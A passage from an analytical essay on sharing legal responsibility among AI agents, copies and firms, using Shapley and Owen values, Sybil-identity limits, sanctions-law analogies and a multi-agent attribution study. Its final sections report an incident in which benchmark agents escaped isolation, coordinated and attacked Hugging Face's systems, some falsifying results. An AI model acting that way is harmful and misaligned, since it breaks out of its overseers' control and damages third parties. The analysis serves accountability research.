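So only the false pairs are stable. If the three were dividing a profit instead, the pairs would be unstable and staying apart would be stable in every sense. One bloc of three would be stable except under delta, where a player who left would get 1/2 because the other two would still count as one player.

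The pairs are stable only if the firms can't pay each other. With a penalty of 100, C bears 50 while A and B are paired. C could pay A 5 to switch partners, leaving A with a net cost of 20 and C with 30. B would then bear 50 and have a reason to make A or C a better offer.

Montero Garcia (1998), in *A Bargaining Game with Coalition Formation*, studied a seller and two possible buyers who can form pairs before they bargain. Each of the three pairs forms with probability 1/3, however weak the second buyer is. If A, B and C behaved the same way, each would pay 1/3 of the bill on average, the same as without false claims. But in each case, one firm would still pay half the bill even though it had only a third of the responsibility.

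In Hart and Kurz's model, each player cares only about its own share, whereas a firm cares about its copies' total share and can let one copy bear more so that the others bear less. Even players who care only about their own shares would not all stay separate in the three-copy example. Any four of the five could form two pairs, which would cut their shares from 1/5 to 1/6 each and raise the fifth player's to 1/3. The parties' agreement to be grouped together is therefore poor evidence that they belong together.

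### When the court fixes the grouping

A firm gains most if it can choose the grouping after it knows what kind of harm occurred. Suppose an AI runs as three copies and two kinds of harm occur equally often. One is the harm in the three-copy example, and the other requires all three copies and one outsider. The AI's average share of responsibility is 0.75 if the copies always count as one bloc and 0.675 if they always count separately. If the firm can choose the grouping after each harm, the average falls to 0.55.

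Fixing the grouping before any harm occurs removes most of this advantage, but a firm that can predict its harms will still register whichever grouping favors it. In this example, it would register the copies as one bloc only if it expected fewer than about 38% of the harms to be of the first kind.

However, a grouping defined by a list of names soon goes out of date. The next table compares a list made in advance with two ways of deciding later who belongs to a bloc.

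| When the court fixes the bloc | Later copies | Retired copies | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the act, from a list | Left out | Remain on the list | Left out |
| At one moment during the act | In the bloc only if they are already running | Left out | In the bloc only if they have already taken over |
| After the harm, from the full record | In the bloc if they took part | In the bloc if they took part | In the bloc if they took part |

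Keeping a retired copy on the list does little harm, because an idle member doesn't change the bloc's total under the Owen value. Leaving out a copy that contributed matters more. If a plan runs for months, there is also no single moment when the court could see everyone who took part.

A court that decides the grouping after the harm has the most evidence, but the parties also have time to rearrange themselves. They might sell a model, end a joint venture or merge two firms once they know which grouping would help them. One way to limit this is to fix the test for membership in advance, apply it to everyone who contributed between the start of the plan and the harm, and disregard any later reorganisation.

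US securities law treats groups of investors similarly. The law firm Pillsbury explains that under the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* rules, a group counts as having acquired any shares that a member buys after the group forms, but transfers between members don't count. By analogy, a copy that a bloc member starts later would join the bloc automatically, and passing a task from one copy to another would change nothing.

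Successors raise a similar problem in sanctions law. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, freezes the property of people and companies it has designated. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes a sanctioned company that reappeared under a new name with new nominal owners and continued the same operations. It also treats transfers shortly before or after a designation as a warning sign. If a firm replaced or sold a model around the time of a harm, a court could likewise ask whether the operation continued and why the change happened then.

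### What another identity costs

If each identity costs money, a firm has a reason to stop splitting at some point. Burnat and Davidson work this out for data sellers, who want larger payments. A split into k names pays only while the gain exceeds the cost of the k − 1 extra names. When a result needs all of n parties and one of them already uses k names, another name adds

$$\frac{n-1}{(n+k-1)(n+k)}$$

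to that party's total. The gain shrinks as k grows, so any fixed cost per name eventually stops the splitting.

The same reasoning applies to blame in threshold harms, where splitting lowers the total. In the three-copy example with a penalty of 100, running as two players instead of one saves the AI's firm about 33. Adding a third saves only about 7 more, and going from three to six saves about 3. A fee of 10 per extra identity would therefore make two players the best choice. The AI's share would then rise from 3/5 with three players to 2/3 with two, still far below the 1 it would bear as a single instance.

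A fee above 33 would also stop the first split, but the saving from splitting grows with the penalty. A penalty of 10 million would require a fee above 3.3 million, which no honest business would pay to register a second agent. Fees therefore work much better against large numbers of identities than against the first split. They don't deter false claims of membership, since two firms that share one registration save a fee.

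Identities may also cost almost nothing. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, based his argument about multiple identities on computers that know each other only through messages and have no central authority to vouch for them. The only direct proof that two identities belong to different machines is a task that one machine could not do alone, and that proof has serious limits:

- A machine with nine times the resources of the weakest machine can pass as nine machines.
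- If the system doesn't test all identities at the same time, one machine can pass as any number.
- If accepted identities can vouch for new ones, a large enough dishonest group can vouch for as many as it likes.
- If different testers don't coordinate their timing, even a weak machine can obtain several identities.

The tests would work if all machines had nearly equal resources, everyone tested every identity at the same time, and each new identity needed more parties to vouch for it than there were dishonest machines. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large system. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later sorted 90 papers on the problem and found that about half either proposed certification by a trusted party or offered no solution.

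A test of resources would not show that AI copies belong together. A firm with enough computing power for nine copies could pass as nine actors, which is the count that pooling is supposed to correct. Douceur's result does not rule out grouping, because a court or public registry can act as the trusted authority, but only for agents whose owners it can identify.

### Three remedies compared

The next table compares three simple remedies on three cases. The copies really are one AI in the first two cases, while A and B are independent in the third. Each entry is the joint share of the players whose grouping is in dispute.

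| Remedy | Three-copy example | Two copies and an outsider, all necessary | A, B and C, all necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grouping | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Registered owner, chosen to suit the harm | 3/5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Presumption of common membership, if nobody rebuts it | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Largest share over plausible groupings | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Grouping by registered owner is easy to apply and predictable, but it lets the parties choose their own groups. A firm can register its copies under several nominal owners, and two independent firms can register under one. The entries show the worst case for this rule because they assume that the parties can anticipate the harm. The rule would do better if a single registration applied to every harm.

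Under a presumption of common membership, the players count as one unless somebody proves otherwise. This corrects the three-copy example, because the AI's firm would have to prove that the copies were independent. But in the third case, the presumption would benefit A and B, and C would have to disprove it even though C may know nothing about their internal affairs.

The burden of proof should depend on who has access to the evidence. The AI's firm has the logs that show who started each copy and gave it instructions, and A and B have the contracts between them, so they should have to prove whichever grouping they ask for. Requiring proof from whoever gains from a grouping wouldn't settle the matter, because every grouping benefits someone. In the three-copy example, the firm gains if the copies count separately, and the outsiders gain if the copies count together.

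A court could also discourage false claims of unity by making each claimant liable for the other's share. If A and B claimed to be one actor, A would pay 25 for itself and another 25 whenever B failed to pay. A would owe 33 as a separate firm, so the claim would not be worthwhile for A if B were more than one-third likely to default.

The court could also apply the same grouping to the next harm. If that harm needed only two of the three firms, A and B could cause it without C, so their bloc would bear the full share of 1. Each would then bear 1/2 instead of 1/3, a loss of about 17, which is larger than the earlier saving of 8.

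### Legal rules that add up holdings

US law already has rules for people who would rather be counted separately. Investors must disclose stakes in a company above a certain threshold. Investors acting together could each stay below it to avoid disclosure, but according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, the law treats them as a single person and adds up their holdings.

The definitions of a group and of ownership are both broad. Under SEC guidance quoted by the law firm Thompson Coburn (2023), whether people form a group depends on all the relevant facts and circumstances, and they can act together without an express agreement. Anyone who shares the power to vote or sell the securities counts as an owner, including through an informal understanding (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, adds up a person's holdings regardless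 of their form and separately covers schemes to evade reporting.

OFAC's 50 Percent Rule is more mechanical. If blocked persons together own at least half of a company, the company is blocked too. Before August 2014, OFAC checked only whether a single blocked person owned that much. Morgan Lewis (2014) gives the example of two blocked persons with 25% each, whose company became blocked under the new rule. The owners need no connection beyond being on the list, and OFAC may have sanctioned them under different programmes. A similar rule for copies would resemble grouping by weights, which would pool rival firms because they license the same model.

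People can easily arrange their holdings to stay below a precise ownership threshold. The venture capital firm GVA Capital had a legal opinion that an investment was not blocked because no blocked person owned half of the entity involved. OFAC nevertheless fined the firm about $216 million in June 2025, because the firm knew that a sanctioned oligarch still had an interest in the investment.

OFAC's 2026 guidance lists further signs of a continuing interest, such as a transfer to a relative, a sale on unreasonable terms or the former owner's involvement in decisions. No single sign is decisive, and the guidance doesn't have the force of law. The law firm Davis Polk thinks the guidance erodes the clear line between ownership and control, while Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes the old rule as the minimum for the checks companies must make. A court grouping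 AI copies would face the same trade-off between a clear rule that firms can plan around and a broader one whose result they can't predict.

Under these laws, adding another person's holdings can only bring a group closer to the threshold, so nobody benefits from falsely claiming to belong. The authorities can therefore group people readily and concentrate on those who deny a connection. With the Owen value, grouping agents as readily would reward A and B. A court could use the same factors as these laws do as evidence of common control, but it would have to apply them to claims of a connection as well as denials.

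### Charging the largest plausible share

The remaining remedy in the table charges the disputed players the largest total they would bear under any plausible grouping. The AI then gains nothing by creating doubt about the grouping, because adding another plausible grouping can never lower the charge. If a court instead averages over the possible groupings, each extra 10 percentage points of probability that the three copies are separate lowers the AI's total by 0.04.

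A court that charges the AI its largest share must still decide what to charge everyone else. In the three-copy example, the AI's largest share is 1. If each of the two outsiders still bears the 1/5 it would bear with no players grouped, the shares total 7/5, so the court would collect 140 for a harm of 100. It could give the extra 40 to a public fund, but the outsiders would still be paying for a harm that the correct grouping assigns entirely to the AI.

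Dividing every charge by 7/5 restores the total but lowers the AI's share to 5/7, so the AI would again profit from doubt. The court could instead charge the disputed players their largest share and charge the others the remainder. This would give the correct result in both examples, with the outsiders paying nothing in the three-copy case and C paying 1/3 in the three-firm case.

In the remaining case in the table, however, the AI pays 2/3 instead of 1/2 because its firm can't prove that the two copies are one. This penalty for missing records might encourage firms to keep better ones. The rule can be much harsher on players who really are separate. If three independent customers had each run one of the copies in the three-copy example, their correct total would be 3/5. A suspicion that they were working together would raise it to 1, so the two outsiders would have good reason to encourage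 that suspicion. A court would need some positive evidence of a connection before applying the rule, and the shared model shouldn't be enough.

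## Applying the calculation to working systems of AI agents

Every example so far has taken the function v as known. In a working system, somebody has to measure v by finding out what would have happened if only some of the agents had acted. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for small teams of language model agents and includes the Owen value among the rules it compares.

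### Measuring v by running the team again

Lu and colleagues run the same tasks with every possible subset of a team and record how often each subset succeeds. v(S) is the average over the tasks and the randomness in the models' output. They mostly measure success, but the method works with any score computed from the record of a run, so an overseer could count harmful outcomes instead. The average describes how a team tends to behave, so to assess a single incident, a court would have to repeat that task many times with some of the agents missing.

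The experiments use four benchmarks: PlanCraft (making items in a game based on Minecraft), WorkBench (office tasks such as scheduling meetings), BrowseComp-Plus (research questions with a fixed collection of documents) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). On each benchmark, Lu and colleagues arrange the agents in four layouts:

- Independent: the agents work alone, and the team's answer is the first successful attempt.
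- Decentralised: the agents share their findings with one another after each round.
- Centralised: an orchestrator assigns the work and writes the final answer, and the workers communicate only with it.
- Hybrid: there is an orchestrator, but the workers also share findings directly.

Each team has four or five workers with fixed roles, plus the orchestrator in the last two layouts. In the main experiments, every agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and each subset attempts 100 tasks in each of three runs.

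Lu and colleagues test two ways of making an agent absent: removal, in which nothing takes over the agent's role, and model replacement, in which a different model takes over with the same instructions and tools. The substitute is GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model also from OpenAI.

### Removal and replacement answer different questions

The orchestrator had the largest removal effect in every team that had one. Removing it lowered success by a Shapley-weighted average of 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the team. Replacing it changed success by only −4 to +3 points. The teams depended heavily on having an orchestrator, but it made little difference which of the two models filled the role.

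Lu and colleagues use an entropy score to measure how evenly a rule spreads credit among agents. The score is 0 if one agent has all the credit and 1 if all agents have the same amount. Replacement spread credit more evenly than removal on PlanCraft's centralised teams (0.93 against 0.58), but less evenly on the decentralised teams (0.47 against 0.71).

When assigning responsibility, replacing an agent is often a better comparison than removing it. An orchestrator shouldn't bear most of the blame for a harm just because no team can run without one. Some earlier researchers gave a value of 0 to any subset of agents that couldn't run, and Lu and colleagues warn that this may confuse an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. Replacement tests whether the harm would have occurred with another agent in the same position, much as courts compare a defendant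 with a reasonable person in negligence cases.

But someone then has to choose the substitute. In a further test on PlanCraft, the small model Llama-3.2-3B took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it had nearly the same effect as removing the agent.

The choice of harm also matters, because an agent's share of one kind of failure may be a poor guide to its share of another. In a system of medical agents, replacing the model behind the specialist slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the score on ethics questions by 6 points. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered the ethics score by 8 points and accuracy by 1.

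An agent with a large share is also not always the best one to repair. On LiveCodeBench, removing the only agent that could write code lowered success by 62 to 64 points in the layouts without an orchestrator, while giving that agent a better prompt added only 2 or 3 points.

### Language models as judges of absent agents

Running every subset is expensive, so other researchers have used a language model to predict from the record what would have happened without a given agent. On PlanCraft, this cost about $7 per layout, compared with $264 for actually removing agents. The predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases, usually because the model predicted success for a team that failed.

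Lu and colleagues measure the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative when guessing the average would have been more accurate. For PlanCraft's centralised teams, R² ranged from about −12 to −39 across four judges. GPT-5.4 did worst, behind even the smaller GPT-5-mini. The judges were better at ranking the subsets, with rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.80.

The judges' errors were uneven. This matters because a uniform overestimate would have a limited effect on the shares, since most of the differences that determine them would stay the same. On LiveCodeBench, a team without its coder never solved a problem. The judges recognised this when the agents worked alone, but gave such teams a substantial chance of success once the agents communicated. If judges made the same mistake about harms, they would make agents look more replaceable than they are.

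Longer reasoning and repeated votes did not reliably help. On the teams with an orchestrator, where the true average success was 0.11 to 0.15, the modified judges overestimated it by 0.43 to 0.47. Actually removing agents also gives noisy results. When Lu and colleagues repeated the removals, the two rankings of subsets had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.86, so a court would need several runs before relying on small differences.

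### The Owen value for workers and an orchestrator

To compute the Owen value, Lu and colleagues put all the workers in one bloc and the orchestrator in another. The modules in these blocs have different roles and are not copies of one agent. Layouts without an orchestrator have only one bloc, so their Owen and Shapley values are equal. The table gives the entropy scores under removal for the other two layouts.

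| Benchmark | Centralised, Shapley | Centralised, Owen | Hybrid, Shapley | Hybrid, Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| WorkBench | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The Owen value spreads credit more evenly than the Shapley value on three of the four benchmarks. In a simple model that explains why, a task needs the orchestrator and any one of four workers. If the agents join in random order, the orchestrator completes the task unless it joins first, so its Shapley value is 4/5 and each worker's is 1/20. If the workers form one bloc and the orchestrator another, the task needs both blocs, so the orchestrator's Owen value is 1/2 and each worker's is 1/8. These shares would give an entropy score of 0.86, which matches the results for BrowseComp-Plus.

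On LiveCodeBench, the coder is as indispensable as the orchestrator. If a task requires both and no other agent contributes, each gets 1/2 under either rule, so the grouping does not change their shares.

The two rules usually ranked the agents in a similar order, with average correlations of at least 0.76. Layouts without an orchestrator raise these averages because the two rules always agree there. An engineer who used the ranking to decide which agents to change would have done about equally well with either rule. The choice would matter much more to a court dividing a bill. In the simple model, the orchestrator ranks first under both rules, but its share is 80 out of 100 under one and 50 under the other.

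### What changes when the agents are copies

The closest thing to copies in these experiments is in WorkBench, where two of the five workers both handle customer records and email with the same tools, and adding the second brings no gain. When agents were scored by removing them one at a time from the full team, most showed almost no importance. The Shapley value still gave them credit because they were useful in smaller teams. In the two layouts without an orchestrator, the rankings from the two methods correlated at only 0.50 and 0.10.

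When some agents clearly matter more than others, Lu and colleagues recommend removing one agent at a time as a substitute that takes less computation than the full calculation. This method can fail when some of the agents are copies. If a harm needs an outsider and either of two copies, removing one copy changes nothing because the other does its work. Each copy then appears to have no effect, although removing both would prevent the harm. If the harm needs both copies, their separate effects add up to 2, as in Shah's case of two necessary steps.

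Removing the whole bloc has an effect of 1 in both cases. Naudot and colleagues call this effect the bloc's set-based counterfactual value. It measures what the copies did together, but it can't divide the responsibility, because removing the outsider also has an effect of 1. The bloc-level Shapley value gives the bloc and the outsider 1/2 each.

The second stage of the Owen value still needs cases in which only some copies act. These cases have to be run live, so that the remaining copies can respond to the others' absence. If an experimenter only deleted one copy's messages from the record of an earlier run, no other copy would take over its work, and interchangeable copies could look indispensable.

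Tests of a single copy can't replace these runs either. Suppose each copy causes a harm in 20% of runs when it acts alone, and one copy's mistake is enough to cause the harm when several act together. If three copies make mistakes independently, at least one does so in 49% of runs. If a shared flaw makes them all fail in the same runs, the figure stays at 20%. Copies of one model probably share many of their flaws, but how many has to be measured.

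### What the measurements would cost

Suppose an AI runs as ten copies that form one bloc, alongside three outsiders that each form their own. Calculating each bloc's share requires values for only the 2⁴ = 16 subsets of the four blocs, but dividing the AI's share among copies that differ requires values for all 2¹³ = 8,192 subsets of the thirteen players.

If the copies are interchangeable, only the number of them that act matters. There are 11 possible numbers, from zero to ten, and eight subsets of outsiders, which makes 88 cases. If the grouping is certain, the 16 cases in which all or none of the copies act are enough. The other 72 are useful when the grouping is disputed, because the 88 values together determine the shares under any grouping of the players.

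The costs in *Agents That Matter* give a rough idea of the money involved. One run of the full removal calculation covered 188 non-empty subsets on WorkBench for about $145, and 92 on BrowseComp-Plus for about $4,165. At those average prices, with 100 tasks per subset, the ten copies and three outsiders would cost:

| Cases measured | WorkBench prices | BrowseComp-Plus prices |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (bloc totals) | $12 | $720 |
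| 88 (interchangeable copies) | $68 | $4,000 |
| 8,192 (all subsets) | $6,300 | $370,000 |

Computing the bloc totals looks affordable for a team of this size. Larger teams would probably cost more per run, and testing a serious harm might require a much more elaborate environment.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger group of AI agents caused real damage in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they can exploit software flaws, when agents from the tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the model repository. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

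OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and about 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. A few coordinators assigned work to many others, but agents also duplicated work and got in each other's way, so they resembled neither a single program nor 700 unconnected actors.

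OpenAI was responsible for the conditions in which the agents acted. According to the company's technical report, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and had given many agents the same credentials for an internal service. On 27 June, its monitoring raised an alert about earlier activity by agents in the tests, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI repaired the internal service after an outage in early July and resumed the tests on 7 July. It detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

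OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. It also describes training that rewarded some forms of cheating and may have made the behaviour more likely. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

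### Three ways to group the agents

Suppose the players are the agents and the developer, and the harm cannot happen without the developer's decisions about the set-up. The table below gives the agents' combined share of responsibility under three groupings, and the developer gets the rest. The numbers illustrate how much the grouping might matter and are not estimates of anyone's actual responsibility.

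| What the harm needs besides the developer | Each agent alone | The 700 participants as one bloc | All agents as one bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 700 participants | 700/701 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Eleven particular participants | 11/12 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any 350 participants | 350/701 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any one participant | 1/701 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All 700 participants and one other agent | 701/702 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

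In the first row every player is necessary, so the developer's share is 1/701 if the agents count separately and 1/2 if they count as one. It would be strange for a company to reduce its share from 1/2 to about 0.1% by launching more agents. But the assumption that every player is necessary is almost certainly wrong for this incident. Agents in separate tests reproduced some of the same steps, so many could probably have replaced one another.

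The second row is loosely based on the eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues classified as the most important coordinators. In the fourth row, at the other extreme, the developer bears almost all the responsibility if the agents are counted separately, and pooling lowers its share to 1/2. Someone who counts the agents separately therefore needs to know how many of them the attack required, while the pooled result is the same in the first four rows.

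Including every agent in the bloc, rather than only the participants, changes the bloc's total only if an agent outside the attack contributed to it. An agent that never found the message board, for example, adds nothing. The last row covers a hypothetical agent that supplied something essential without joining the attack. About 500 agents used the board without taking part, so a real calculation would have to check what they shared.

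The developer could also belong to the agents' bloc, since it owned and ran all of them. That bloc would bear the whole responsibility unless the court added outsiders, such as the makers of the flawed software. Without outsiders, pooling changes nothing, so the developer's share in the first row falls back to 1/701. A level structure allows the agents to form their own subgroup inside the firm, which returns the developer's share to 1/2.

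The division of responsibility should not change who pays, because OpenAI is responsible for both its set-up and its agents. It would matter to someone deciding how much of the problem came from the models' behaviour and how much from the test conditions.

### The evidence a real calculation would need

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. They estimate that these cover slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified commands or results, apparently as small tests. The investigators spent around $400,000 in computing credits and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes.

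Even complete records would show only what happened when everyone took part. Early on 12 July, many agents, including all eleven main coordinators, stopped at once for unknown reasons, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. This was a poor test of what would have happened without the coordinators, because ordinary participants stopped too, and the agents had already gained extensive access and were failing to find what they wanted.

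The natural way to measure v would be to rerun the incident. Investigators would need a sealed copy of the environment, the original tasks and enough repetitions to allow for chance. They would also need the main model, which OpenAI has made inaccessible even to its own researchers. They could use another model instead, but the results would then describe that model's behavior.

Pooling makes the task much smaller. If all the agents form one bloc, A, and the developer is the only other player, D, the agents' share is

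$$\Phi_A=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{A\})+1-v(\{D\})\bigr]$$

where v(N) = 1. That leaves two unknowns. Simply removing the developer would say little, since no agents run unless somebody launches them. Replacement gives the unknowns a more useful meaning: v({A}) is the harm these agents would have done under a more careful developer, and v({D}) is the harm a better-behaved model would have done in the same set-up. With both replaced, the harm should be close to 0.

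Suppose the harm would have had a 20% chance of happening with a careful set-up, and a 40% chance with a better-behaved model. The agents would then bear 0.4 of the responsibility and the developer 0.6. There is some evidence about how much a careful set-up would have helped. OpenAI reports that the safeguards it uses for released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, and Wijk and colleagues think one of these, a cyberattack filter, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But OpenAI had switched that filter off to measure what the models could do, so a careful developer might also have left it off and isolated the agents better instead.

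The second figure is harder to estimate. Some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a possible substitute, joined the attack, but through a message board that the other model's agents had built. Their participation therefore doesn't show what Sol would have done in the same set-up by itself.
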